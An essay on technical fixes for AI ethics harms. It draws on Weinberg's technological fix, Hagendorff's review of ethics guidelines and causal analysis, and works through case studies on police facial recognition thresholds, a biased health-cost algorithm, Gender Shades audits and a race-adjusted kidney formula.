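# Technical fixes for AI ethics problems: fairness, explainability, privacy and robustness

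## What a technical fix is

Computer systems that learn from data now help to decide who gets a loan, which benefit claims officials investigate and whose face the police pick out of a photograph. Such systems can wrong people. In response, a legislature can restrict their use, or the institution that runs them can change its practice. Engineers can also make a technical fix, which is a change to the system itself. Much of the practical work in AI ethics consists of technical fixes, and most of them aim to improve fairness, explainability, privacy or robustness. These four goals also feature prominently in published guidelines on ethical AI.

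British police forces tried a simple fix in 2024. After an event, officers can run a picture through software that looks for the same face among stored images, which the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) calls retrospective facial recognition. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a stricter setting, which reduced the bias considerably. It withdrew the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to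 14%, according to council documents cited in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*.

### Models, labels, scores and thresholds

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, called its training data, rather than from rules that someone wrote out. In many systems each example has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For a face-matching model, the label is the identity of the person in the picture, which is rarely in dispute. In other systems, the label is often a stand-in for what the users care about. A court may want to know who will commit another crime, but its records list only the people the police arrested again, so a model trained on those records learns to predict arrests.

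Most such models produce a score rather than a yes or no. The score expresses how likely an outcome is or, with faces, how alike two pictures are. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, and three people in a database score 91, 78 and 64 against a picture from a shop camera. With a threshold of 60, the officer receives three names, of which at least two are wrong. With a threshold of 80, the officer receives only the first. If the man in the picture is the one who scored 78, the stricter threshold removes him and one innocent person from the list but leaves the other innocent person on it.

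The police chiefs changed that one number and left the model as it was. The share of searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, fell from 56% to 14%. That fall does not measure how many real suspects the forces lost, because some of the missing leads were presumably the false matches that the change was supposed to remove.

A technical fix is a change to a system's data, model, outputs or interface that is meant to remove a harm without changing the institution or social conditions around the system. The threshold changed the outputs. Engineers could instead have added more photographs of Black women to the training data, retrained the model with a penalty for unequal errors, or put a warning on the screen beside every match. None of these changes has to address an underlying cause, meaning a condition that would bring the harm back later, there or elsewhere.

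Fairness means that a system's decisions and mistakes do not burden some groups more than others without good reason. Explainability means that people can find out why a system reached a result. Privacy means that a system does not expose personal facts about the people whose data it uses. Robustness means that a system keeps working when someone manipulates its inputs or conditions change.

### Weinberg's question

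The idea is older than its use in AI. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces the phrase in part to the Watts riots of that August, a week of unrest in Los Angeles that followed harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's advisers that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and suggested air-conditioning the slums. In a second letter, he estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He admitted to a colleague that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but thought it might work and might hold off further riots long enough for deeper social changes to take effect.

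A year later, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) gave the idea a general form. Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, and that solving it means persuading them all to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. Solving a technological problem depends on far fewer decisions. So, paraphrasing the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader, he asked how far technology could supply remedies "without first having to remove the causes of the problem".

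Weinberg's examples vary widely in quality. The safer car, which he took from Nader, protects people in a crash even if nobody drives more carefully. The intra-uterine device requires one decision, whereas the pill requires a woman to keep up her resolve every day. He granted that the device met only part of the problem in places where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that it had done more for peace, by making a large war suicidal, than religious teachers had done in centuries of trying to make people good.

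Weinberg did not think this peace was secure, and he used it to illustrate the weakness of fixes in general. They tend to be "incomplete and metastable", he wrote, and to replace one social problem with another. A metastable state lasts only until something disturbs it. The bomb's peace was metastable because whoever struck first still had a great advantage, and because the gap between rich and poor nations would have to close eventually. He proposed to steady it mostly with more technology, namely civil defence and nuclear plants to desalinate seawater. But he conceded his opponents' main point, that technology "will never replace social engineering". It could give reformers more options and "buy time".

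The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer replied to Weinberg about a decade after his first speeches on the subject. They accepted technical fixes such as safer cars and polio vaccine, which fit values that people already hold, but they thought poverty was different. Weinberg had written as though mass production had largely dealt with it, whereas part of being poor is having less than others, which more goods do not change. In the exchange that Johnston recounts, Weinberg answered that social fixes also have bad side effects, and go wrong more often because they address the underlying problem. This is a reasonable warning about reform, but it does not answer the objection that he had misdescribed the problem. In later years he moved some way towards his critics' position. His plans for nuclear power came to combine safer reactors with new institutions, in which permanent bodies of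 specialists would look after clusters of reactors far from any town.

### When a fix can be expected to work

In *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules for predicting which technical fixes will work. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, describes them.

The first rule is that the technology must embody most of the link from cause to effect. A vaccine meets this rule because it acts on nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even when a "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system, such as that of the United States, delivers it. The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria, though they need not be unanimous. Vaccines have met opposition on moral and practical grounds since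 their earliest use, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute, so doctors, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate around them. The third rule is that research contributes most when it improves an existing standard technical core. The first vaccine came from trial and error and folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast this with the teaching of reading. No teaching method has stayed dominant for long, and they found no compelling evidence that methods had become more effective even over a century. Both fields have been researched extensively, as Hill relates in *Three rules for technological fixes*, but nobody can put knowledge about reading into a vial. It has to reach children through teachers' training, incentives and the way a school is organised, and it can get lost at each stage. For problems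 like this, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to fund research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and not to advertise it as a cure.

Of Weinberg's examples, the stronger car meets these rules but the hydrogen bomb does not. The car protects its occupants directly, and road deaths can be counted. The bomb keeps the peace only through the judgement of the leaders who control it, and there is no way to count the wars that did not happen.

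The police threshold is a harder case. A higher threshold removes weak matches no matter who runs the search, and it adjusts software that forces already had. But the police had no agreed test of success. The council had raised the threshold to reduce bias, while the forces judged the result by the number of leads. When those measures conflicted, nothing in the software could determine which should take priority. Many fixes in AI ethics have the same problem, because people disagree about what the fixes are supposed to improve.

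The rules also don't establish whether a fix is the best option, since a fix might pass all three and still be worse than a change in the law. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose treating the rules as a screening procedure within a wider process of choosing technologies and making policy, which seems right.

### Is "technological fix" a reproach?

In everyday use, "technical fix" is usually an insult, suggesting something quick and cheap that will cause more trouble than it cures. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) want to make the term neutral. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that requires no change in social norms and little political power or economic incentive to change how individuals behave. Electric cars are one of their examples. Under this definition, whether a given fix is any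 good is a separate question that has to be answered with evidence. They mainly argue that past failures show, at most, that future failure is likely. They add that people with different values may reasonably judge the same results differently, and that a stopgap is sometimes what is needed.

Hight and Norbisrath (2021), in *The social nature of technology fixes*, go further and argue that fixes are value neutral. They point out that eyeglasses are a fix nobody complains about. Their least favorable example is a Montana copper smelter whose owners installed a device in 1923 to remove arsenic from the smoke. The device cut emissions to about a third of their previous level, but by some estimates 25 tons a day still went up the chimney. The company sold the captured arsenic to insecticide makers, who spread it over fields in the American South. Hight and Norbisrath blame these problems on how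 people used the device and what they expected of it.

It is easier to accept that the term "technical fix" is neutral than that the fixes themselves are. The term can simply describe what someone changed, but a fix also leaves existing arrangements in place, which suits some people better than others. Johnston (2018) reports in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* that the philosopher Arne Naess made this complaint in the 1970s, arguing that reliance on fixes tends to favour current ways of life and the interests bound up with them. Sætra and Selinger themselves classify techno-fixes as politically conservative.

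### Solutionism, publicity and law

Technological solutionism is the assumption that a social problem has a technical answer and should be stated to fit that answer. Evgeny Morozov popularized the term in 2013. (Sætra and Selinger use "techno-solutionism" differently, for ambitious attempts to remake social norms through technology.) *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) shows this attitude at work in the Dutch government's coronavirus app. In April 2020, ministers wanted an app to relieve the health workers who were tracing infected people's contacts by hand and could not keep up. By the time the app came out that autumn, its purpose was to find contacts faster and more completely than those workers could. Officials had planned a smartphone app throughout but had revised the problem it was meant to solve. The tracers' overwork became what Siffels and Sharon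 call an "orphan problem", one that sets off the search for a solution and is then left behind. A person can apply a technical fix without assuming that it answers the social problem, as Weinberg did when he spoke of buying time.

An organisation can also use ethics as publicity, advertising its concern while leaving the harm as it was. Siffels and Sharon cite a related term, "technology theatre", for elaborate but ineffective procedures that hide the lack of a solution. A fix is real if it reduces the harm, as the police threshold did while it lasted. The threshold was hardly a publicity exercise, since the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it complained that nobody had told it earlier. But secrecy also shuts out the people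 affected. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* argues that people who will live with a fix should have a say well before it is finished. The police forces that wanted more leads could press their case with the council, while people the software might wrongly pick out had no way to do so.

Law and institutional reform are meant to change people's duties and habits. Howard Scott, an American campaigner for government by engineers, liked to illustrate how technical fixes differ with a story about streetcars. As Johnston retells it, passengers kept falling off the crowded outside platforms, and laws, policing and public education all failed to stop them riding there. The problem ended when engineers built cars without platforms.

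A technical fix would solve only part of the problem with police use of face matching. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and calls for further enquiries before an arrest. A stricter threshold would give those officers fewer wrong names, but they would still need training in how to use the rest. Earlier that month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. A legal duty could have kept the 2024 threshold in place when the forces objected to it.

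## Why AI ethics guidelines favour problems with technical solutions

An AI ethics guideline is a document in which a government, company or research group sets out principles for AI systems. Few have any legal force. Researchers had collected about 200 of them by 2023, and most repeat the same values, including several that engineers already know how to build into software. Hagendorff noticed this overlap and tried to explain it in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020).

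### A comparison of 22 guidelines

Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, searched Google and five academic databases for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles". He followed the first 25 results, then checked the references and a public inventory for anything he had missed. He left out documents more than five years old, those not in English and most of those about a single country, but kept American and Chinese ones because of those countries' weight in AI. He also dropped most company policies, except for a few that press coverage had made well known, such as Google's and Microsoft's. An issue counted only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. These are his counts for 12 of the 22 issues he tracked:

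| Issue | Guidelines discussing it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency, openness | 16 |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 16 |
| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 |
| Solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion | 11 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Future of employment, worker rights | 9 |
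| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Hidden labour and environmental costs | 2 |

The last row covers the low-paid people who label training data and screen abusive content, as well as the energy and materials that AI consumes.

The 22 documents are not all independent, because four are reports from the research institute AI Now and two are successive versions of one document from the engineers' association IEEE. A single organisation's interests could therefore change a count by up to four.

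Almost all the guidelines suggested that many of the problems they described had technical solutions, but only two contained any technical explanation, and one of those had very little. *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, in Lab Manager, describes a later review by a Brazilian team that also found that most guidelines stated principles without proposing practical methods.

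### Does being measurable explain it?

Hagendorff observes that the issues mentioned most often are those "for which technical fixes can be or have already been developed". His explanation is that values such as fairness and privacy are easier than others to express mathematically, so an engineer can set a target and show that a system meets it. In 2020 he used this mainly to explain how the values were put into practice. In *Blind spots in AI ethics* (2021), he also uses it to explain why ethicists discuss these values at all. He argues that engineers choose problems they can solve, and ethicists then adopt those problems and add philosophy to them. He concludes that harms without a technical remedy get neglected.

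Hagendorff's own table only partly supports the opening observation. "Common good, sustainability, well-being" has no agreed formula but scores 16, the same as safety. Human oversight scores 12 and explainability 10, although computer scientists have written a lot of software for explaining models. Hagendorff lists accountability, which scores 17, among the values that lend themselves to mathematics, but it mostly means that somebody has to answer for what a system does.

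He could reply that explainability ranks low only because he counted it separately from transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) grouped the two together in a review of 84 guidelines, and the combined category appeared in 73, more than any other. But responsibility and the avoidance of harm each appeared in 60, while privacy, which has some of the most exact mathematics in the field, appeared in 47.

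A different problem with the conclusion about neglect is that some of the neglected harms are easy to measure. Electricity use can be measured in kilowatt-hours and a data labeller's pay in dollars. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 published measures of AI's sustainability, most of them covering the energy use or emissions of a whole system. Hagendorff himself offers a better explanation for this neglect. He describes these harms as externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction, and points out that many of those people live far from the rich countries where AI companies and most guideline authors work. If that is why the guidelines omit these harms, the omission has little to do with whether they can be expressed mathematically.

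Guidelines may mention privacy and discrimination so often simply because these are serious matters, rather than because they have technical solutions. Most people would consider a leaked medical record or a wrongful arrest a serious harm even if no technical fix existed. Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, notes that Richard Mason listed privacy among four ethical issues of the information age in 1986, long before most of the techniques AI engineers now use to protect it. Justice was already a principle of American medical research ethics in the 1970s. The law is another possible explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that have survived into legislation, and companies had to obey discrimination and data-protection law before they wrote any AI principles. Some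 of the agreement must also come from imitation, since Hagendorff himself calls many of the codes "mere echoes of each other".

Some evidence supports Hagendorff's explanation. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines proposing technical solutions for transparency came mostly from the private sector, while data-protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) summarises a study of 112 documents in which Schiff and colleagues found that companies concentrated on technical matters such as algorithmic bias, and public bodies on matters such as unemployment. So the availability of a fix probably influences some authors. Companies may also favour technical problems because they can work on them without changing their business. Separating these causes would require checking whether a value became more common in guidelines after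 researchers learned to measure it. Hagendorff's counts can't show this because they pool documents from several years.

Guidelines have also changed since Hagendorff counted them. *Ethics Without Teeth?* surveys 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national and the rest from bodies such as the OECD and the G7. Environmental sustainability appears in all the Asian declarations and in 75% of the European ones, where it is as common as fairness and more common than privacy (50%). These figures need some care because one researcher did all the coding, a bare entry in a list of principles was enough to count, and the paper's abstract and body are inconsistent about how widespread accountability is. A country can also endorse sustainability in the hope that AI will help the environment, without mentioning the electricity AI uses. Hagendorff had already found guidelines like that in 2020.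 Still, it is no longer safe to say that guidelines leave out the environment.

### The claim about a "male" ethics

Hagendorff also offers a weaker explanation, separate from the argument about mathematics. In the 1980s the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that men typically approach moral problems through an "ethics of justice", based on rules and logic, and women through an "ethics of care", based on relationships and feelings. Hagendorff suggests that AI guidelines reflect the male approach, and cites the gender of their authors as evidence. Women made up 41.7% of authors overall, but 31.3% without the reports from AI Now, an organisation led mainly by women, whose work he considers closest to an ethics of care. The share was lowest, at one of 13 authors, in a guideline that concentrated on technical solutions, written by a community of researchers on fairness and accountability in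 machine learning.

He could count authors in only 11 of the 22 documents. The two groups he contrasts differ in more than sex. AI Now studies the social effects of technology and the other group mostly builds it, so their training may explain the difference just as well. His table also counts against his claim that almost no guideline discusses AI in connection with welfare, social responsibility or ecology. Sixteen of the 22 discuss the common good, sustainability or well-being, and 11 discuss solidarity or inclusion. Psychologists have long disputed Gilligan's generalisation. The argument about measurement does not depend on this one.

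### What measurement leaves out

Hagendorff argues more persuasively in *Blind spots in AI ethics* that making a value measurable requires reducing a complicated social idea to something calculable. The result, he says, is usually a narrow and conservative version of that idea.

The usual privacy techniques make it harder to identify an individual in a dataset. But a company can often work out facts about one person from what other people have disclosed, so a person's privacy depends partly on choices they never made. Better protection can even lead companies to collect more sensitive data, by opening up sources that privacy concerns had kept closed. Technical fixes for fairness are similarly narrow. An engineer can equalise the rate of mistakes between two groups, but if only one group can afford lawyers, the same mistake will harm the other much more. An explanation may accurately describe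 how a system reached a decision without showing that the decision was justified, or that a machine should have been making it.

This criticism holds whatever reasons guideline writers had for choosing privacy, because the engineers who implement it still have to choose a version that software can check. But a narrow measure can be very useful. The British police chiefs learned from a laboratory's measurements of false matches that their face-matching software was biased.

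Hagendorff sometimes asks for too much social change in place of technical fixes. He calls privacy a workaround and says the real problem is the intolerance that makes some information dangerous to reveal. That may be true, but a worker whose employer would dismiss her for an illness needs privacy until the employer changes. Weinberg similarly thought technical fixes could provide time to address underlying problems.

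### Ethics as engineering

Hagendorff tends to write about AI ethics as a single field that has gone wrong. Ratti (2025) argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the name covers three activities. "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does with commitments a society already has, such as human rights, and requires little knowledge of how the system works inside. For example, it might involve checking whether a program that handles mortgage applications excludes people on unlawful grounds. "Ethics in AI" treats an unfair or intrusive result as a design failure, so its practitioners change the training data, the learning procedure or the finished model until the results reflect the value they have chosen. "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the people around it change each other. For instance, a program that recommends articles may narrow its users' views, but how far depends on what else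 they read.

Technical fixes belong to ethics in AI, which Ratti describes as an engineering outlook that treats ethics as a matter of "techno-fixes". Most guidelines belong to ethics and AI, so Ratti thinks critics are wrong to expect them to be specific enough to apply directly. In Ratti's view, principles work more like a constitution, which particular communities have to turn into rules. By that reasoning, the lack of technical detail in 20 of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines is not a fault in itself. But most of those guidelines also implied that technical solutions existed. When a guideline implies this without naming any solutions, engineers have to settle moral questions themselves, such as which definition of fairness to use.

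The preference for measurable values is much easier to see in the tools than in the guidelines. Prem reviewed more than 100 proposals for putting AI ethics into practice. Privacy accounted for 19% of the issues they addressed, fairness for 18% and explainability for 16%, and 39% of the approaches were algorithms or software. Prem counted 12 algorithmic approaches each for fairness and explainability but only three for accountability, for which the proposals were more often conceptual frameworks or standard forms for describing a system. These figures are based on each proposal's stated purpose, and Prem did not test whether any of the proposals worked.

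More recent reviews show much the same concentration. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026) examined the 938 tools in an OECD catalogue as of July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness, and very few tools dealt with the environment. Explainability was also rare. This seems to contradict Prem, but the review used the OECD's labels, which separate explainability from transparency.

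Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues found in 84 AI ethics guidelines. Fairness had 367 measures, and together with transparency, privacy and trust it accounted for about 90% of the total. The other seven principles had only 79 measures, although they include responsibility and the avoidance of harm, which each appeared in 60 guidelines. Trust appeared in only 28 guidelines but had 84 measures, nearly all about how people interact with a system's output.

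These figures partly reflect the method, because a search for measures will favour values that people can measure. Even so, the large gap between the two lists suggests that measurability influences what engineers build more than what goes into guidelines. Hagendorff made a similar but narrower claim in 2020, that the measurable values "tend to be implemented in terms of technical solutions", and it holds up well. It is less clear whether the measures help anyone. Only about 27% came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that its users actually suffered.

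Engineering research can define a value very differently from other fields, as it does with fairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from fields such as law, sociology and communication. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. To achieve it, 39 discussed changing the algorithm or model, while only five discussed legal regulation. Of the 25 papers from other fields, 23 treated fairness as a product of history and power, and seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair and should perhaps not exist.

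The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because papers in the second group were chosen partly because they criticised engineers' approaches to fairness. The engineers are also less complacent than the definitions suggest. Several of the engineering reviews say that statistical methods do not address the root causes of discrimination.

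## How to tell a symptom from a cause

Critics often say that technical fixes treat symptoms and leave the cause alone. They are sometimes right, but the charge is too easy to make, because almost any harm has a long history and a critic can nearly always find something in it that a fix left out. Testing the charge requires a definition of a cause and a way to tell whether a fix has missed one that matters.

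### What counts as a cause

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, or make it more or less likely. The change has to work through the supposed cause and not by some other route. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but it is a symptom in the strict sense, because pushing it back up makes no difference to the weather.

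By this standard, any fix that reduces a harm acts on one of its causes. Critics who say such a fix treats only a symptom usually mean that other causes remain and will bring the harm back. Evidence can count for or against that prediction.

An AI harm can have causes at four levels. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and it ranks women too low. The model may be at fault, perhaps because it is too crude to handle careers with gaps in them. The cause may also be the data or the label. If the model learned from managers' past ratings, and those managers underrated women, even an excellent model will underrate them. The third level is the institution. The company may want staff who can stay late without notice, or its recruiters may never look below the top ten names. The fourth is society, where mothers do most of the childcare and so find it harder to stay late. All four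 can be causes at once, since changing any of them could change who gets hired.

People who have different levels in mind tend to talk past each other. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) describes an argument after a program for sharpening photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". Some people defended this as a correct technical explanation, while others were angry that he had overlooked years of scholarship on causes beyond the data. Zajko adds that blaming the data can be a way to avoid responsibility, because it places the source of the problem outside AI.

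Institutional causes are easy to miss because they may have nothing to do with software. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from safety engineering to look for them. Analysts map a whole procedure, ask how each step could treat someone unfairly, and propose changes. The researchers tried this on hiring at a machinery company and a public university, and found possible sources of unfairness in up to 27% of the process elements. Their remedies included independent review and collective decisions. Staff agreed with most of the proposals but warned that local circumstances might hinder them. The method finds risks, so the 27% does not show how many applicants were treated unfairly.

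### Structural injustice

Social causes are the hardest to identify, because no one may be at fault. The main example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her job cost too much, so she finds one further away and spends her savings on a car to get to work. She then learns that the new landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. Everyone she deals with obeys the law and most treat her decently, yet she may end up homeless.

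Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when social processes put a large group of people at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more power or opportunity. Many people keep these processes going by pursuing their own interests within accepted rules. In Woodward's terms, no single person's behaviour is much of a cause, since Sandy would be little better off if one landlord had been more generous to someone else. The rules and habits together are a cause, and changing them takes many people.

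An AI system can pass on structural injustice without adding errors of its own, which is why Zajko argues that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression.

### Two tests for a fix

Two tests can show whether a fix has missed an underlying cause. The recurrence test is whether the harm returns while the fix is still in place. The displacement test is whether it reappears elsewhere, for example in another system, among different people or as a different kind of harm.

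Both tests depend on stating the harm in advance. A change to one hospital's software might stop it from passing over sick Black patients, but it could not end the difference in health between Black and white Americans. Defenders who name only the narrow harm will nearly always declare the fix a success, and critics who name only the broad one will nearly always call it a failure, so it is better to name both and judge the fix on each.

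### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, 46.5% of those who qualified would have been Black, rather than 17.7%.

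The software did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, on the theory that expensive patients are the sickest, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions made them look healthier than they were.

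To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. This is close to what Woodward means by an intervention. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The hospital would have been somewhat worse at finding expensive patients if it had predicted chronic conditions instead of total cost, since the highest-risk group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

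The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in a test, not in hospitals using the new version. In 2019 the researchers still hoped the manufacturer would include the change in a later product.

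If the harm is that the software ranks Black patients behind healthier white ones, the new label removed most of it. The label may be unable to remove all of it, because hospital records list a chronic condition only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor can still look healthier than they are.

The broader harm is that Black patients get less care for the same illness, and a better label would not remove the reasons for that. All the patients in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poor people can still lack transport, time off work or childcare. They also cite research on Black patients' distrust of the health system and on doctors' prejudices. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the preventive care recommended to them when their doctor was Black. A better label would bring more Black patients into the programme,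 where extra nurses might make up for some of these obstacles, but patients outside it would still face them.

Acting at a higher level is not always more effective. The hospital already had an institutional safeguard, in which doctors reviewed patients with moderately high scores and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. So the doctors corrected very little of the bias, and much less than changing the label could have.

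### Face analysis and wrongful arrests

Companies have fixed face-analysis software more thoroughly, but the harm that worries people most has continued. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the test set had similar numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. In the 2017 tests, the programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

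The three companies received the first audit's results before publication, and all of them released new versions within about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
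| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Accuracy did not fall for anyone else as a result. The companies had not seen the test photographs, so they could not have trained their programs on them. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident.

This is a success on the harm the audit measured, but the displacement test gives a worse result. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates similar to those the other companies had started with. The improvement also did not carry over to every other use of face software. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, they wrongly matched Asian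 and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Collecting more varied data also created a privacy problem. To improve its results, IBM assembled a dataset of faces from Flickr photographs without the users' consent to use them for face recognition.

The serious risk of facial recognition is that police will search for a suspect's face and arrest the wrong person, whereas nobody goes to jail because a program mistakes a woman for a man. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In one case, police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 over an attempt to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on the match. In another case, a Tennessee woman spent six months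 in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had nothing to corroborate the software's result (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

Better software would probably have prevented some of these arrests, since a false match was among their causes. But when the culprit's photograph is not in the database, even excellent software can return only innocent people or nobody. Whether one of them is arrested then depends on the police. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* blames officers who treat a list of candidates as grounds for arrest when it should be the start of an investigation.

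A rule that a match is only a lead can also fail the recurrence test. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's policy already forbade officers to treat a match as proof of identity, and that a detective ignored it. In November 2026 a federal judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused, at that stage, to shield the detective from personal liability. If the ruling stands, other detectives will have a stronger reason to check a match before making an arrest.

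The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, holds that police face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). If the harm is that the police can identify anyone from a picture, then improving the software makes it worse. Changing the error rates could not answer this objection, because the objection is to the institution's purpose.

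Still, the audit had effects well beyond the software. Campaigners and legislators cited it when they called for limits on police use, and several American cities banned the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law was in place. These decisions were not due to the audit alone, since they came during mass protests over police violence. But measuring a fault in the model helped people argue about the institutions using it.

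### The kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The formula they use is a statistical prediction fitted to data, so it can go wrong in the same ways as AI, though it is not AI in the usual sense. A version that American hospitals widely used from 2009 took account of age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its designers included the multiplier because Black participants in their data had better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level.

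This mattered for transplants. An American adult who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to 20 or below, and people who have waited longer get higher priority. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same blood result, and the formula gives the white patient an estimate of 18. The Black patient's estimate would be 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, so the Black patient would have to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time, while the white patient could start at once.

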